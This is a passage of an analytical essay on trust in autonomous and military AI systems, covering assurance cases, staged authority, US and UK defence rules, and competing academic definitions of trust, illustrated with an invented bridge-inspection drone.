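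Simulation is faster, but it can reveal only the failures its programmers have made possible. If turbulence under bridges causes a collision in one real flight in 500, and the simulator leaves that turbulence out, a million simulated flights will not reveal the problem. Máté and colleagues report that several researchers want learning and self-adapting systems to be verified throughout their lives rather than certified once.

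### An assurance case for one drone

Organisations can set out such claims and their limits in an assurance case. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) defines this as a collection of explicit arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. Tate rejects the idea that developers can build trust into a system, and calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and avoids undesirable actions, and that the people it is meant to work with dependably use it correctly.

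The bridge drone's makers might claim that it can inspect steel road bridges in daylight and hit something on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000. They also require the operator to recall it if the wind exceeds 10 metres per second. They argue that the drone finds the cracks it should, that it flies safely within the wind limit, and that operators will recall it when the wind exceeds that limit. The evidence in this example is invented.

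| Part of the claim | Evidence | Assumptions | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misses fewer than 1 in 20 cracks at least 5 mm wide | It found all 60 known cracks on test bridges | Cracks on other bridges look similar | A new camera; concrete bridges |
| Within the wind limit, it hits something on fewer than 1 flight in 1,000 | 3,000 flights without a collision | Daylight, steel bridges, similar weather | New flight software; flying at night |
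| Operators fail to recall it in fewer than 1 in 10 cases of excessive wind | 30 operators each had one surprise drill, and all recalled it | Operators are as alert at work as in the drill | A new display; supervising several drones at once |

Writing the case out exposes a gap. Suppose the wind rises above the limit on 2% of flights, and operators fail to notice on up to 10% of those. As many as 2 flights in 1,000 will then continue in excessive wind. If all of these ended in collisions, the drone would break the overall claim even though every row of the table is correct. The makers could program it to return by itself, or allow flights only on days when the forecast is well below the limit. A buyer who had heard only about the 3,000 clean flights would probably not have noticed the problem.

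The University of York's 2022 guidance on the safety assurance of autonomous systems in complex environments deals with this kind of gap. Developers who follow it first define the operating context, then derive their safety requirements from hazardous situations in that context. They argue separately that the system will remain safe if it leaves that context. For the drone, the third row starts such an argument, but 30 drills are too few to support it.

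The drills may also overstate how well operators normally perform. Tate describes AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments but did not improve detection in clinical practice, where costs rose and some patients' outcomes were worse. One explanation he cites is the laboratory effect, in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Surprise drills reduce this effect, but an operator who has heard about them from a colleague may still watch the wind more closely than usual.

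### What the operator needs from the case

A commander deciding whether to permit the drone's use needs the whole assurance case, or the advice of someone who has examined it. For the operator, by contrast, Tate says the aim is appropriate reliance, which depends on the interface, training and familiarisation as well as testing.

She can't recheck 3,000 flights, but she can check most of the assumptions behind them. Before take-off, she could use a short list to confirm that the bridge is steel, that it is daylight and that the wind is below 10 metres per second. The display could check the software version and not start if nobody has approved it. In training, she should learn what happens above the wind limit, so that she doesn't treat it as excessive caution. She can check an assumption only if she knows about it, and the officers of the *Royal Majesty* probably did not know what assumptions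 about the GPS were built into their autopilot.

Operators also have to report back to the company. If the drone passes within a few centimetres of a cable, only the operator may know. A company that receives such reports from 200 sites can notice a pattern in what each operator would take for bad luck.

Evidence that reassures people may have little to do with assurance. Tate recalls that when American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother were on the first flight. He observes that this was irrelevant to regulators but might well have influenced the public. Their presence showed that some well-placed people were confident, which is evidence about the aircraft only if they had good reasons.

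### Widening permission as evidence accumulates

An organisation can give an autonomous system authority in stages instead of banning it or permitting it fully. *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, proposes limiting what a system may do at first, so that its failures do little harm, and relaxing the limits as confidence grows. MITRE defines trustworthiness as a system's real competency given its authority and the possible consequences of its actions. By that definition, a drone that is trustworthy over an empty field may not be trustworthy over a crowd.

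MITRE compares this with the rules for extended flights by twin-engine airliners. US rules long kept these aircraft within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport where they could land if an engine failed. From the 1980s, as engines proved more reliable, regulators allowed approved airlines to fly up to 120 minutes away, and later 180.

More reliable engines justify routes that go farther from an airport. Suppose each engine fails once in 50,000 hours and a flight lasts ten hours. The chance that either engine fails is about 20 in 50,000. If the nearest airport is an hour away, the chance that the other engine then fails before landing is 1 in 50,000, so the chance of losing both is about 1 in 125 million. If the airport is three hours away, the chance of losing both triples to about 1 in 42 million. Because this chance depends on the square of the failure rate, engines that fail once in 87,000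 hours would bring it back to about 1 in 125 million.

Under the 3/*n* rule, it takes about 260,000 engine hours without a failure to support that rate. No pilot could fly that many hours, but 50 twin-engine aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, would log them in about nine months.

The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. Contaminated fuel or the same maintenance error on both engines would make it far too optimistic. Shared causes of failure are a bigger problem for drones that all run the same program.

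MITRE's comparison with engines has another weakness. An engine runs in much the same way one hour from an airport as three hours away, so its record on short routes is good evidence for long ones. Giving an autonomous system wider permission, however, often changes its environment. If the bridge drone has flown only over closed roads, its record is weak evidence of how its obstacle detection will cope with moving lorries. A sensible next stage would be to fly it over one open lane at a quiet hour, rather than over a busy motorway.

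Supervisors in the first stage can also make a system look more reliable than it is. Suppose a safety pilot watches each of a drone's first 300 flights and takes over on six of them to prevent a collision. The team can report 300 flights without a collision, but without the pilot the drone would probably have hit something on about 2% of them. The next stage removes the pilot, so his takeovers should count as failures.

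### When to withdraw permission

Several reasons to withdraw permission are already in the assurance case, as the conditions that void it. If the wind exceeds the limit, permission should end for that flight. If engineers change the obstacle software, permission should lapse on every drone with the new version until they repeat the relevant tests. It should also lapse if someone finds an error in the evidence, for example that the testers left out flights on which the drone lost its signal.

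Deciding how many failures are too many is harder. A drone that averages one collision per 1,000 flights has a 63% chance of at least one collision in its next 1,000, so a single collision doesn't disprove a claim of that rate. The company could wait for a fourth collision within 1,000 flights before rejecting the claim, since four or more would happen only about 2% of the time at the claimed rate. But a drone five times worse than claimed would still have about a 26% chance of passing this test, with three collisions or fewer.

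It therefore makes sense to suspend permission after the first serious failure, investigate, and then decide whether to withdraw it. That decision should depend more on the cause of the failure than on the number of failures. If a bird struck the drone, flights can probably resume the next day. If the drone failed to recognise a common kind of cable, all the other drones have the same weakness and should stay on the ground.

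The organisation should set these rules in advance, because operators' trust can take several trials to fall after a fault, and people who urgently need a system have a motive to explain away its failures. A rule works only if somebody is watching for the conditions that trigger it, so permission should end when monitoring stops.

### What US and British defence rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It covers weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. It doesn't cover unarmed drones or autonomous cyber capabilities.

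The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. These must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected and stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The earlier version used the word "ensure", which Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, considers a stronger requirement. The newer wording is more accurate about testing, because no number of successful trials can ensure that a weapon will not fail, but it also leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides what is sufficient. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, although it makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

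Its rules on change resemble the conditions that void an assurance case. After initial operational testing, the department must test any further changes to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use, but some are exempt, including certain supervised defences against incoming attacks. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. Before a weapon is fielded, the reviewers must also verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data and use. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

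The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear information about the weapon's status, which actions are theirs, and how to switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained, and must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, including under enemy interference. These requirements are close to what calibrated trust needs, but an operator who passes a course on a weapon's limits can still overtrust it in the field.

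The directive was due for replacement in late 2026. In March, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still summarised the 2023 requirements. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. In late September, the South Korean newspaper 세계일보 (Segye Ilbo), citing the *Washington Post*, reported that the new version was not yet public (*미·러 주도로 빠진 'AI 무기 안전장치'*). It also relayed anonymous accounts that American and Russian diplomats at UN talks had removed draft wording requiring AI weapons to operate predictably and reliably.

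People do not always follow written requirements. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Those principles come from a 2021 memo rather than a binding instruction, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects. Even so, the three officials' uncertainty is worrying because withdrawal depends on monitoring.

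The Pentagon is also trying to approve some systems faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. When tests suggest low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. They must also reuse other organisations' test results. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reported a corrected version in November.

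Time-limited approval is a form of staged authority, and the memo is right that delay also has risks when drones are already attacking. Reusing test results makes sense too, because three units with 1,000 failure-free trials each can together support a claim that none could support alone. But combining results is valid only if the conditions are similar. A jammer tested in a desert may behave differently in a city full of radio signals, and officials under pressure to approve it within days may not consider the move a material change.

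The UK Ministry of Defence's rules for AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, published in November 2024. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card made in collaboration with the ministry's science laboratory, summarises the publication's main requirements. People who work with AI systems must have the qualifications and experience to understand the systems' behaviour and limits. Designers must make systems transparent enough for operators to understand and predict them. The ministry must assess each system's performance and risks throughout its life.

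The card connects these rules with a 2018 argument by Heather Roff and David Danks. They argued that operators can trust a simple weapon because it behaves consistently, but that a weapon that learns and adapts needs a deeper trust, based on an understanding of its dispositions. They also argued that military purchasing and training did not give operators that understanding. The British rules address this problem. According to the card, they cover qualifications, design and assessment, which can support well-calibrated trust but do not show that operators have it.

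### The US Air Force and AI agents

In September 2026, the US Air Force was debating how far to trust AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, wrote that getting leaders and operators comfortable with agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. Comfort is a doubtful goal because an operator can be comfortable with an untrustworthy agent.

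The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine across the armed forces in April, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. In the revised doctrine, the Pentagon anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a person initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The proposed change would have people monitor AI, which they often do badly because operators with other work tend to miss the failures of reliable automation. To justify the change, the Air Force would need evidence about both the agent and the people monitoring it.

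*Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals* (Military Times, 2026) describes an April plan to give everyone basic knowledge of AI and to make people in AI roles prove their skills rather than just complete a course. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall considers simulations and exercises the key to building trust in the drones that are to fly alongside crewed fighters. They would let pilots safely see how the drones fail, provided that the simulated drones fail in the same ways as the real ones.

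Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and supplies the service's equipment, has also adopted a staged plan. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes four phases: listing the command's data and uses of AI, organising their oversight, training people and providing tools. The command must meet the criteria for each phase before it starts the next. These phases control how the command prepares for AI, so it would need a separate set to control what each agent may do.

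*‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports on an Air Force conference panel about defences against drones. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the defence company Epirus, expects people to approve each action at first, later only to start the process, and eventually to be outside it. He said that trust matters most when operators have seconds to respond, and called his case for directed-energy weapons "physics fact". Even if physics explains how a beam can disable a drone, only testing can show how often the software will aim it at the right one, and Epirus has an interest in the result. Hiatt's sequence is a form of staged authority, but in Barrett's account he doesn't say what evidence would justify each step.

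For an agent, that evidence can be hard to collect, because its mistakes may be less obvious than a collision. Suppose an agent drafts refuelling schedules and a human planner approves each one. After 3,000 approvals with no reported mistakes, its makers ask for permission to issue schedules directly. If planners notice only half of all serious mistakes, the upper bound on the rate of serious mistakes is 3 divided by half of 3,000, which is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 1,000. If they have been approving drafts without reading them, the record supports no bound. The Air Force could find out by having other planners check a random sample in detail. A sample of 300 without a serious mistake would support a claim that the rate is under 1 in 100, as long as nobody had updated the agent in the meantime.

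## Why trust has no single definition

Suppose a planner checks 300 of an agent's refuelling schedules in detail, then lets the agent issue the next one without reading it. Some researchers would count that action as trust. Others would first want to know what she expects of the agent, and a few would deny that anyone can trust software.

Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. They also disagree about whose trust counts, because a commander and a member of the public depend on a system in different ways from its operator. They differ too on whether people trust a single function, the whole system or the company that made it, and on whether people can trust something that has no motives.

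### Two operators and four definitions

Ana and Ben inspect bridges for the same company. Each can send up the drone or climb the bridge on a rope, and a missed crack could injure drivers and get the inspector fired. Ana expects the drone to succeed on 90 inspections in 100, but thinks she would succeed on 95 by climbing. She uses the drone only because her manager insists. Ben expects the drone to succeed on 60 in 100 and thinks he would succeed on 40 by climbing, and he chooses the drone freely.

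Lee and See's definition is about what Ana and Ben expect, and Mayer and colleagues' definition is about what Ana and Ben are willing to risk. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an introduction for people who test military AI, takes a third definition from Razin and Feigh. By that definition, a person trusts another party when she gives it power over some of her goals and believes she could not have achieved them better on her own.

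| What counts as trust | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting the drone to help (Lee and See) | Yes, strongly | Only weakly |
| Being willing to depend on it (Mayer and colleagues) | No, she would rather climb | Yes |
| Giving it power over a goal one could not achieve better alone (*Developing AI Trust*) | No | Yes |
| Using it | Yes | Yes |

Ana trusts the drone more than Ben does by Lee and See's definition, and less by the next two. Their behaviour doesn't distinguish them. A manager who wanted to raise trust would work with Ben if she meant trust as an attitude, and with Ana if she meant trust as willingness. She may not need to raise either operator's trust. If the drone succeeds on 90 inspections in 100, Ana's expectation is correct, and so is her preference for the rope if she is right about her own skill. Ben's expectation is 30 points too low, but he already makes the right choice.

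Combining definitions doesn't resolve the disagreement. In 1998, Rousseau and colleagues defined trust as a psychological state comprising an intention to accept vulnerability, based on positive expectations of another's intentions or behaviour. Ana has the expectations but not the intention, while Ben has the intention but only a weak expectation to base it on. A definition that requires both may exclude Ana and Ben, even though they each launch the drone every day.

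Even one article can use the word "trust" in more than one sense. *Developing AI Trust* uses it both for the act of giving a system power over a goal and for a cognitive state, such as an attitude, belief or expectation. Ana gives a system that power without the belief that is supposed to go with it.

### Whose trust, and in what

During the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Developing AI Trust* presents these shootdowns as a failure to account for trust. The Patriot operators had time to examine the tracks, conclude that they were not missiles and stop the engagements. They didn't, because their training had taught them to trust the system rather than question it when it reported something unusual.

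The Army's trust came earlier and concerned a different decision. The Army knew that the Patriot's autonomous mode had problems in defence against aircraft, but judged it suitable for defence against missiles. The Patriot intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged in that war. This was good evidence that it could destroy missiles, but almost none that it could distinguish aircraft from missiles. Prewar tests had included tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights, whereas friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war.

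Saying that "the military trusted the Patriot" conflates these judgements. The operators may not even have trusted it in Lee and See's sense, since people taught to let a system fire may do so without forming any view of how well it works. If so, the remedy would have required both more accurate expectations and instructions to question the system.

As the stakes rise, more people's trust matters. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) argues that armed forces need their own personnel to trust autonomous systems enough to use them, the public to trust the armed forces, and allies to have confidence in each other's developments. *Trust by Design?* adds diplomats, who want to prevent accidents and reassure adversaries. It also cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which 54% were wary of trusting AI. The survey measured general attitudes, so it can't show whether drone operators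 overtrust their drones.

People may also trust a machine because they trust someone connected with it. Balis and O'Neill (2022) give an example in *Trust in AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the parachutes. The army made the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed, which helped restore the regiments' confidence.

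One safe landing is weak evidence about the machine. If it packed one parachute in every 100 badly, the supervisor would still have a 99% chance of landing safely. The soldiers were learning more about the supervisor than about the packing, because a supervisor who expects to jump with a randomly chosen parachute cannot pick out a good one and so has a strong reason to keep the machine in order.

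Balis and O'Neill propose five "trust points": the purpose for which people use the AI, its data, its processing, its outputs and the organisation around it. They hold that the five multiply, so a zero on any of them makes overall trust zero. Suppose a commander scores four of the points at 0.9 but the data at 0.1, because she suspects an enemy has tampered with it. The average is 0.74, but the product is 0.07, which is closer to how willing she should be to act on the output.

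No measurements support the rule, however, and the score depends on the number of headings. Five scores of 0.9 multiply to 0.59, and a sixth score of 0.9 would lower the result to 0.53 without any change in the system. Trust in the purpose also includes society's willingness to allow the use as well as the operator's, so the combined score doesn't measure any one person's trust.

### Counting the definitions

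In *The Meanings of Trust*, a paper from the 1990s, McKnight and Chervany compared how 60 books and articles defined trust. These came from psychology (23), sociology, economics and political science (19), and management and communication (18). Some located trust in institutions, such as the banking rules that make it safe to deposit money. Some treated it as a person's general tendency to trust. Others defined it as a belief, feeling or behaviour directed at a particular person or thing. Thirty-six of the 60 used more than one of these categories.

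Half of the works McKnight and Chervany reviewed defined trust by the attributes people see in the party they trust. McKnight and Chervany sorted the 80 attributes these works listed into 16 groups. Benevolence or caring came up 14 times, competence and good intentions ten times each, and honesty seven times.

The way the works were chosen makes the field look more divided than it is. The sample consists of works that other researchers cited or whose view of trust was unusual, and it leaves out many that adopted someone else's definition. It is good evidence that many definitions exist, but not of how often researchers disagree in practice. A field in which 950 papers used one definition and 50 each invented their own would look very fragmented in a sample chosen this way.

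They think much of the variety in definitions is justified, because people need different things from those they trust. A patient mainly needs her doctor to be competent, while a child depends on a parent's benevolence. These needs can also change within one relationship. If the doctor would earn more from one treatment than another, the patient also has to care about the doctor's motives.

Definitions of trust also differ partly because academic disciplines approach it differently. Sociologists tend to see trust in social structures, some psychologists see it in personality, and economists tend to see it as a rational choice. In *What Trust Means in E-Commerce Customer Relationships*, McKnight and Chervany (2001) combined these meanings in a typology of disposition to trust (mainly from psychology), institution-based trust (from sociology), and trusting beliefs and trusting intentions (both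 mainly from social psychology).

The typology was meant for online shoppers, but it suits operators well. A drone operator may be wary of machines in general (disposition), but have confidence in the authority that certified this drone (institution-based trust), believe that the drone will find the cracks (belief) and be willing to depend on it (intention). Ana has a strong trusting belief and a weak trusting intention, and Ben has the reverse. With the typology, we can describe this difference without deciding which of them "really" trusts the drone.

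The word "trust" also has many meanings in everyday language. *Trust and distrust definitions* (McKnight and Chervany, 2001) reports that three unabridged dictionaries had an average of 17 definitions of "trust", compared with fewer than five for "cooperation", "confidence" and "predictable".

*Developing AI Trust* gives larger counts, all second-hand. It credits Gefen with finding more than 100 definitions of trust in technology in the academic literature, but the work it cites is about online shopping. Its figure of more than 60 measures for AI and autonomous systems comes from Razin and Feigh, who counted questionnaires rather than definitions. The two counts can differ because two questionnaires can measure the same idea in different words.

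The article also cites a 2023 study by Probasco, Toney and Curlee, which found that nearly 14% of 322,000 peer-reviewed papers on AI, or about 45,000, include a keyword related to trust. There are more than a dozen such keywords, and some researchers use them interchangeably while others distinguish between them. The figure therefore shows how popular the vocabulary is, but it is weak evidence of how many of those papers study trust, and even weaker evidence of how many define it differently.

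### Whether a machine can betray anyone

Some philosophers would say that neither Ana nor Ben trusts the drone, whatever they expect of it. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. People who trust depend on another's goodwill, so they can be betrayed as well as disappointed. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose walks were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because he had never walked for their benefit.

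On this view, an operator relies on her drone as Kant's neighbours relied on him. If it crashes, she may be angry, but it has not let her down in the way a colleague could. She can reasonably feel betrayed by its makers if they knew of the fault and hid it. Balis and O'Neill report a stronger version of this argument from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who holds that nobody needs to trust an AI because engineers can design it for accountability and people can answer for its failures.

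Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, draw a related distinction for autonomous weapons. One type of trust depends only on judging that something is predictable or reliable, and people can trust any artefact in this way. In their slides *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call this "thin" trust. It works only in known contexts, where a soldier can tell what the trusted party will do. "Thick" trust also works in new contexts, because the soldier knows why the trusted party acts.

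Roff and Danks argue that soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle, because what it does can be explained in purely mechanical terms, but need thick trust in fellow soldiers, because battlefields change quickly and no training can cover every situation. The autonomous weapons they consider would make plans and respond to changes in context, so they could do something new even in familiar surroundings, which undermines thin trust. These weapons would also lack human beliefs and desires, so a soldier's usual way of explaining what people do might not apply to them, which undermines thick trust. Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy paradoxically leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

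That conclusion is doubtful as a claim about how people behave, since the people in the Georgia Tech evacuation experiment followed a robot without knowing why it chose its route. It is much more convincing as a claim about what people have good reason to do, because a soldier has less reason to trust a weapon whose behaviour she can neither predict from its record nor explain.

Thick trust also differs from the trust that Baier described because it doesn't require goodwill. A general may understand an enemy commander's reasons well enough to predict the enemy's moves on unfamiliar ground, without expecting any goodwill from him. Similarly, an operator might understand how a surveillance drone weighs a speedboat against a missing fishing boat well enough to predict what it would do in an untested situation, even though it doesn't care about the fishermen. Engineers and trainers can help operators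 understand the drone better, but they can't give it goodwill.

Balis and O'Neill reply to the philosophical objection by suggesting that positive expectations of how an artificial agent will behave may be enough for trust, whether or not it has intentions. This fits an operator's decision about whether to rely on a system. If two drones would behave identically in every situation, she would have no reason to rely more on one because it also meant well.

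An operator never knows how a drone would behave in every situation. Between people, goodwill helps to cover cases that nobody foresaw. A pilot who has never discussed engine fires with her wingman can still expect him to help if she has one. A drone's good record gives its operator no such assurance about situations the record doesn't cover, so she can have positive expectations with no basis. Positive expectations may be enough for trust to exist, but safe reliance requires good grounds for them.

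Baier's distinction still matters for blame and repair. An operator who feels betrayed by a drone may accept an apology that its programmers wrote in advance, when she should be asking the makers why they sold it. Even so, measuring moral trust in machines can be useful. Malle and Ullman's participants rated robots as more or less sincere and ethical. Their ratings show what people expect of a robot, and those expectations can affect how people use it even if the robot has no motives.

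### Why developers cannot build trust in

Tate's more practical objection to the word "trust" is that people use it for different needs and then look for a single solution. He quotes Flournoy, Haines and Chefitz (2020), who write that testing should "build trust" with the commander who deploys a system and the operator who delegates a task to it. But the commander needs evidence to authorise the system's use, while the operator needs to rely on it at the right times.

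Other people need different evidence. For a self-driving car, Tate expects the vendor to want assurance about profit and liability, the buyer about price and safety, and the regulator about compliance with the law. Members of the public who will never buy the car want to know that it won't harm them. A thorough report on its legal compliance might satisfy the regulator but not a cyclist, who wants to know whether the car will detect her.

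Tate argues that trust is not an attribute of a system, although many companies and officials say that developers should "build in" trust. Developers can't produce trust alone, the way a watchmaker can build accuracy into a watch, because it depends on the people who will use, regulate or live alongside the system. Developers often have to find out by trial and error, with those people, what role the system should play and what it should explain.

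He makes a similar point about transparency. An explanation that helps an operator decide when to intervene may be useless to a regulator, although the metaphor of transparency suggests that everyone who looks through a clear enough window will see the same truth and develop the same trust.

Design and testing can't guarantee suitable trust, but design does affect trust. Mercado and colleagues' fuller displays helped people reject bad recommendations, and test pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS depended partly on its design. Developers can make suitable trust more likely, but then have to check with operators whether they have succeeded.

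Tate prefers to talk about trustworthiness. His test for it requires that a system works well, that it avoids harm, and that its intended users dependably use it correctly. A self-driving car that needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom fails the third requirement, even if it drives well.

The third part of the test makes trustworthiness depend on the crew. Suppose the bridge drone succeeds on 95% of inspections when its crew uses it correctly and never succeeds otherwise. A crew that uses it correctly 98% of the time will complete about 93% of inspections, while a crew that does so 80% of the time will complete 76%.

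Tate's test is a sensible way to judge a drone and its crew together, but it complicates calibration, which compares an operator's trust with the system's trustworthiness. An operator who trusts the drone too much may stop checking the wind and so use the drone incorrectly. By Tate's test, her overtrust then makes the drone less trustworthy, which changes the standard her trust is compared with. Researchers can avoid this by comparing her trust with how the drone performs when people use it correctly, and by measuring separately how often she uses it correctly.

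The test also doesn't remove the need for a concept of trust. Tate accepts that how well people work with a system often depends directly on how inclined they are to rely on it, and he says this "operator trust" is closest to the ordinary meaning of trust. His criticism is most useful to people who write requirements and policies, and it gives researchers who study operators less reason to change what they study.

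### When calibrated trust answers the wrong question

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) instead criticize researchers for asking too often whether people trust AI to the right degree. They use "bidirectional alignment" to mean, roughly, that people and AI tools work out together what the problem is and how to approach it, rather than one accepting or rejecting the other's answer.

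In one thought experiment, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, but it has no trees for shelter. The storm gets worse, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The recommendation was correct and the hiker was right to believe it, but waiting for the fog to clear or turning back might have been better than taking either path.

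Benk and Sokol separate three levels of decision. The lowest is the choice itself, such as left or right. Above it is the choice of strategy, such as following a rule, moving in small steps or delegating the decision to a tool. The highest concerns the structure of the problem, including its goals and alternatives. Calibrated trust helps only with judging whether a tool is trustworthy enough to delegate to.

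They argue that calibration works for "small-world" problems, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a crack, where people know or can find out the options and possible outcomes. It works badly for "large-world" problems, where people can't list the outcomes or haven't settled their goals. Calibration assumes that someone can say which answers were correct, that this standard stays the same, and that the options are fixed. All of these assumptions can fail in a large-world problem.

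A commander searching for a missing fishing boat might use software that ranks sectors of sea by how likely the boat is to be there. If the top sector turns out to be right 70% of the time, she can calibrate her trust to that rate. But she must also decide whether to send a helicopter crew out in the dark, and the software's accuracy doesn't determine how much risk to the crew is acceptable. After hours of looking at a map that shows only the chance of finding the boat, she may also give the crew's safety less weight than she did at the start.

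The older theory can account for part of the hiking example, because Lee and See define trust in relation to a person's goals. A hiker who trusted the tool only to name the shorter path had calibrated trust, while one who trusted it to get them home safely was overtrusting it. The example therefore shows the danger of trusting a system to do more than it does, but it doesn't show that the concept of calibration fails.

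This answer does not resolve the objection about large-world problems, since a hiker who knows exactly what the tool can do still has to think of waiting as an option. But the objection supports less than the paper's title suggests. Benk and Sokol offer an argument and an invented case rather than an experiment, and they state that they do not consider trust irrelevant. They object to using calibration as a general-purpose approach to decisions made with AI.

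How much this affects operators depends on their work. A pilot whose aircraft automatically pulls up to avoid a mountain has no doubt about what success means, and a bridge inspector has little doubt. A staff officer who uses an agent to compare campaign plans may have no settled measure of success, and well-calibrated trust in the agent's forecasts will contribute much less to a good decision.

### One definition, several or none

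Researchers have good reason to keep trust as one concept with several dimensions. An operator may judge a drone's capability, reliability and purpose separately, but makes a single decision about whether to launch it. A concept that covers all three lets researchers ask how these judgments combine, and whether high capability can make up for a doubtful purpose. Ullman and Malle's experiment also supports at least two dimensions of trust.

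A broad concept can become meaningless, though. If trust includes every favourable judgement of a system and also the use of it, then the claim that trust leads to use can hardly be false. Researchers need to distinguish each judgement from the others and from the behaviour they want to explain. They could do this with a single agreed definition, with several explicit definitions, or without using the word "trust" at all.

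A single definition would make studies easier to compare, and *Developing AI Trust* recommends a shared glossary for this reason. But any single definition would leave out something important. If trust is an attitude, Ana's trust is high, but a researcher who measured only her attitude would not expect her to use a rope as soon as her manager stopped insisting on the drone. If trust is a willingness, Ben's is high, but a researcher who measured only that would miss that he expects the drone to fail four times as often as it does.

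A glossary also doesn't determine how operators interpret "trust" in a questionnaire. An operator who reads "I trust this drone" will answer according to her own sense of the word. McKnight and Chervany point to the same problem in research on love, where scientists probably use a much narrower concept than the people they study.

Dropping the word "trust" would remove that ambiguity. Tate would replace it with "assured trustworthiness" for what authorities need and "appropriate reliance" for what operators need. Lawyers already tend to use other terms. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that developers of AI usually speak of trust, while legal discussions are most often about whether people can exert appropriate control.

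Control can't replace trust in every case. An operator can't control a surveillance drone that is beyond radio range, and can only decide beforehand whether to send it. Reliance can't always replace trust either. Ana and Ben rely on the drone equally, but if their manager lifted the rule requiring them to use it, Ana would stop and Ben would carry on. To predict this difference, researchers have to know what each of them expects and is willing to do. They could call these states "expectation" and "willingness" instead of "trust", but they would still have to measure them.

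It therefore seems best for researchers to use several definitions of trust and state which one they mean. McKnight and Chervany similarly ask researchers to acknowledge the various types of trust and specify which they are examining. A researcher would say whose trust she measured, in what, for which task, and whether she meant an expectation, a willingness or a behaviour. For example, she could report "bridge inspectors' expectation, on a scale from 0 to 100, that this drone will find cracks at least 5 mm wide in steel". Anyone combining the results of many studies could then keep expectations separate from willingness, and leave out studies that don't say which they measured.

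Such descriptions are long, and readers will shorten them to "trust" again. That does limited harm in conversation but more in a contract or regulation, so Tate's advice to avoid the word is sound there. A company can't test whether its drone meets a requirement that "operators must trust the system", and it could satisfy one version of that requirement by persuading operators to ignore the wind limit. A testable requirement would be that, after two days' training, at least nine operators in ten recall the drone when the wind exceeds 10 metres per second.
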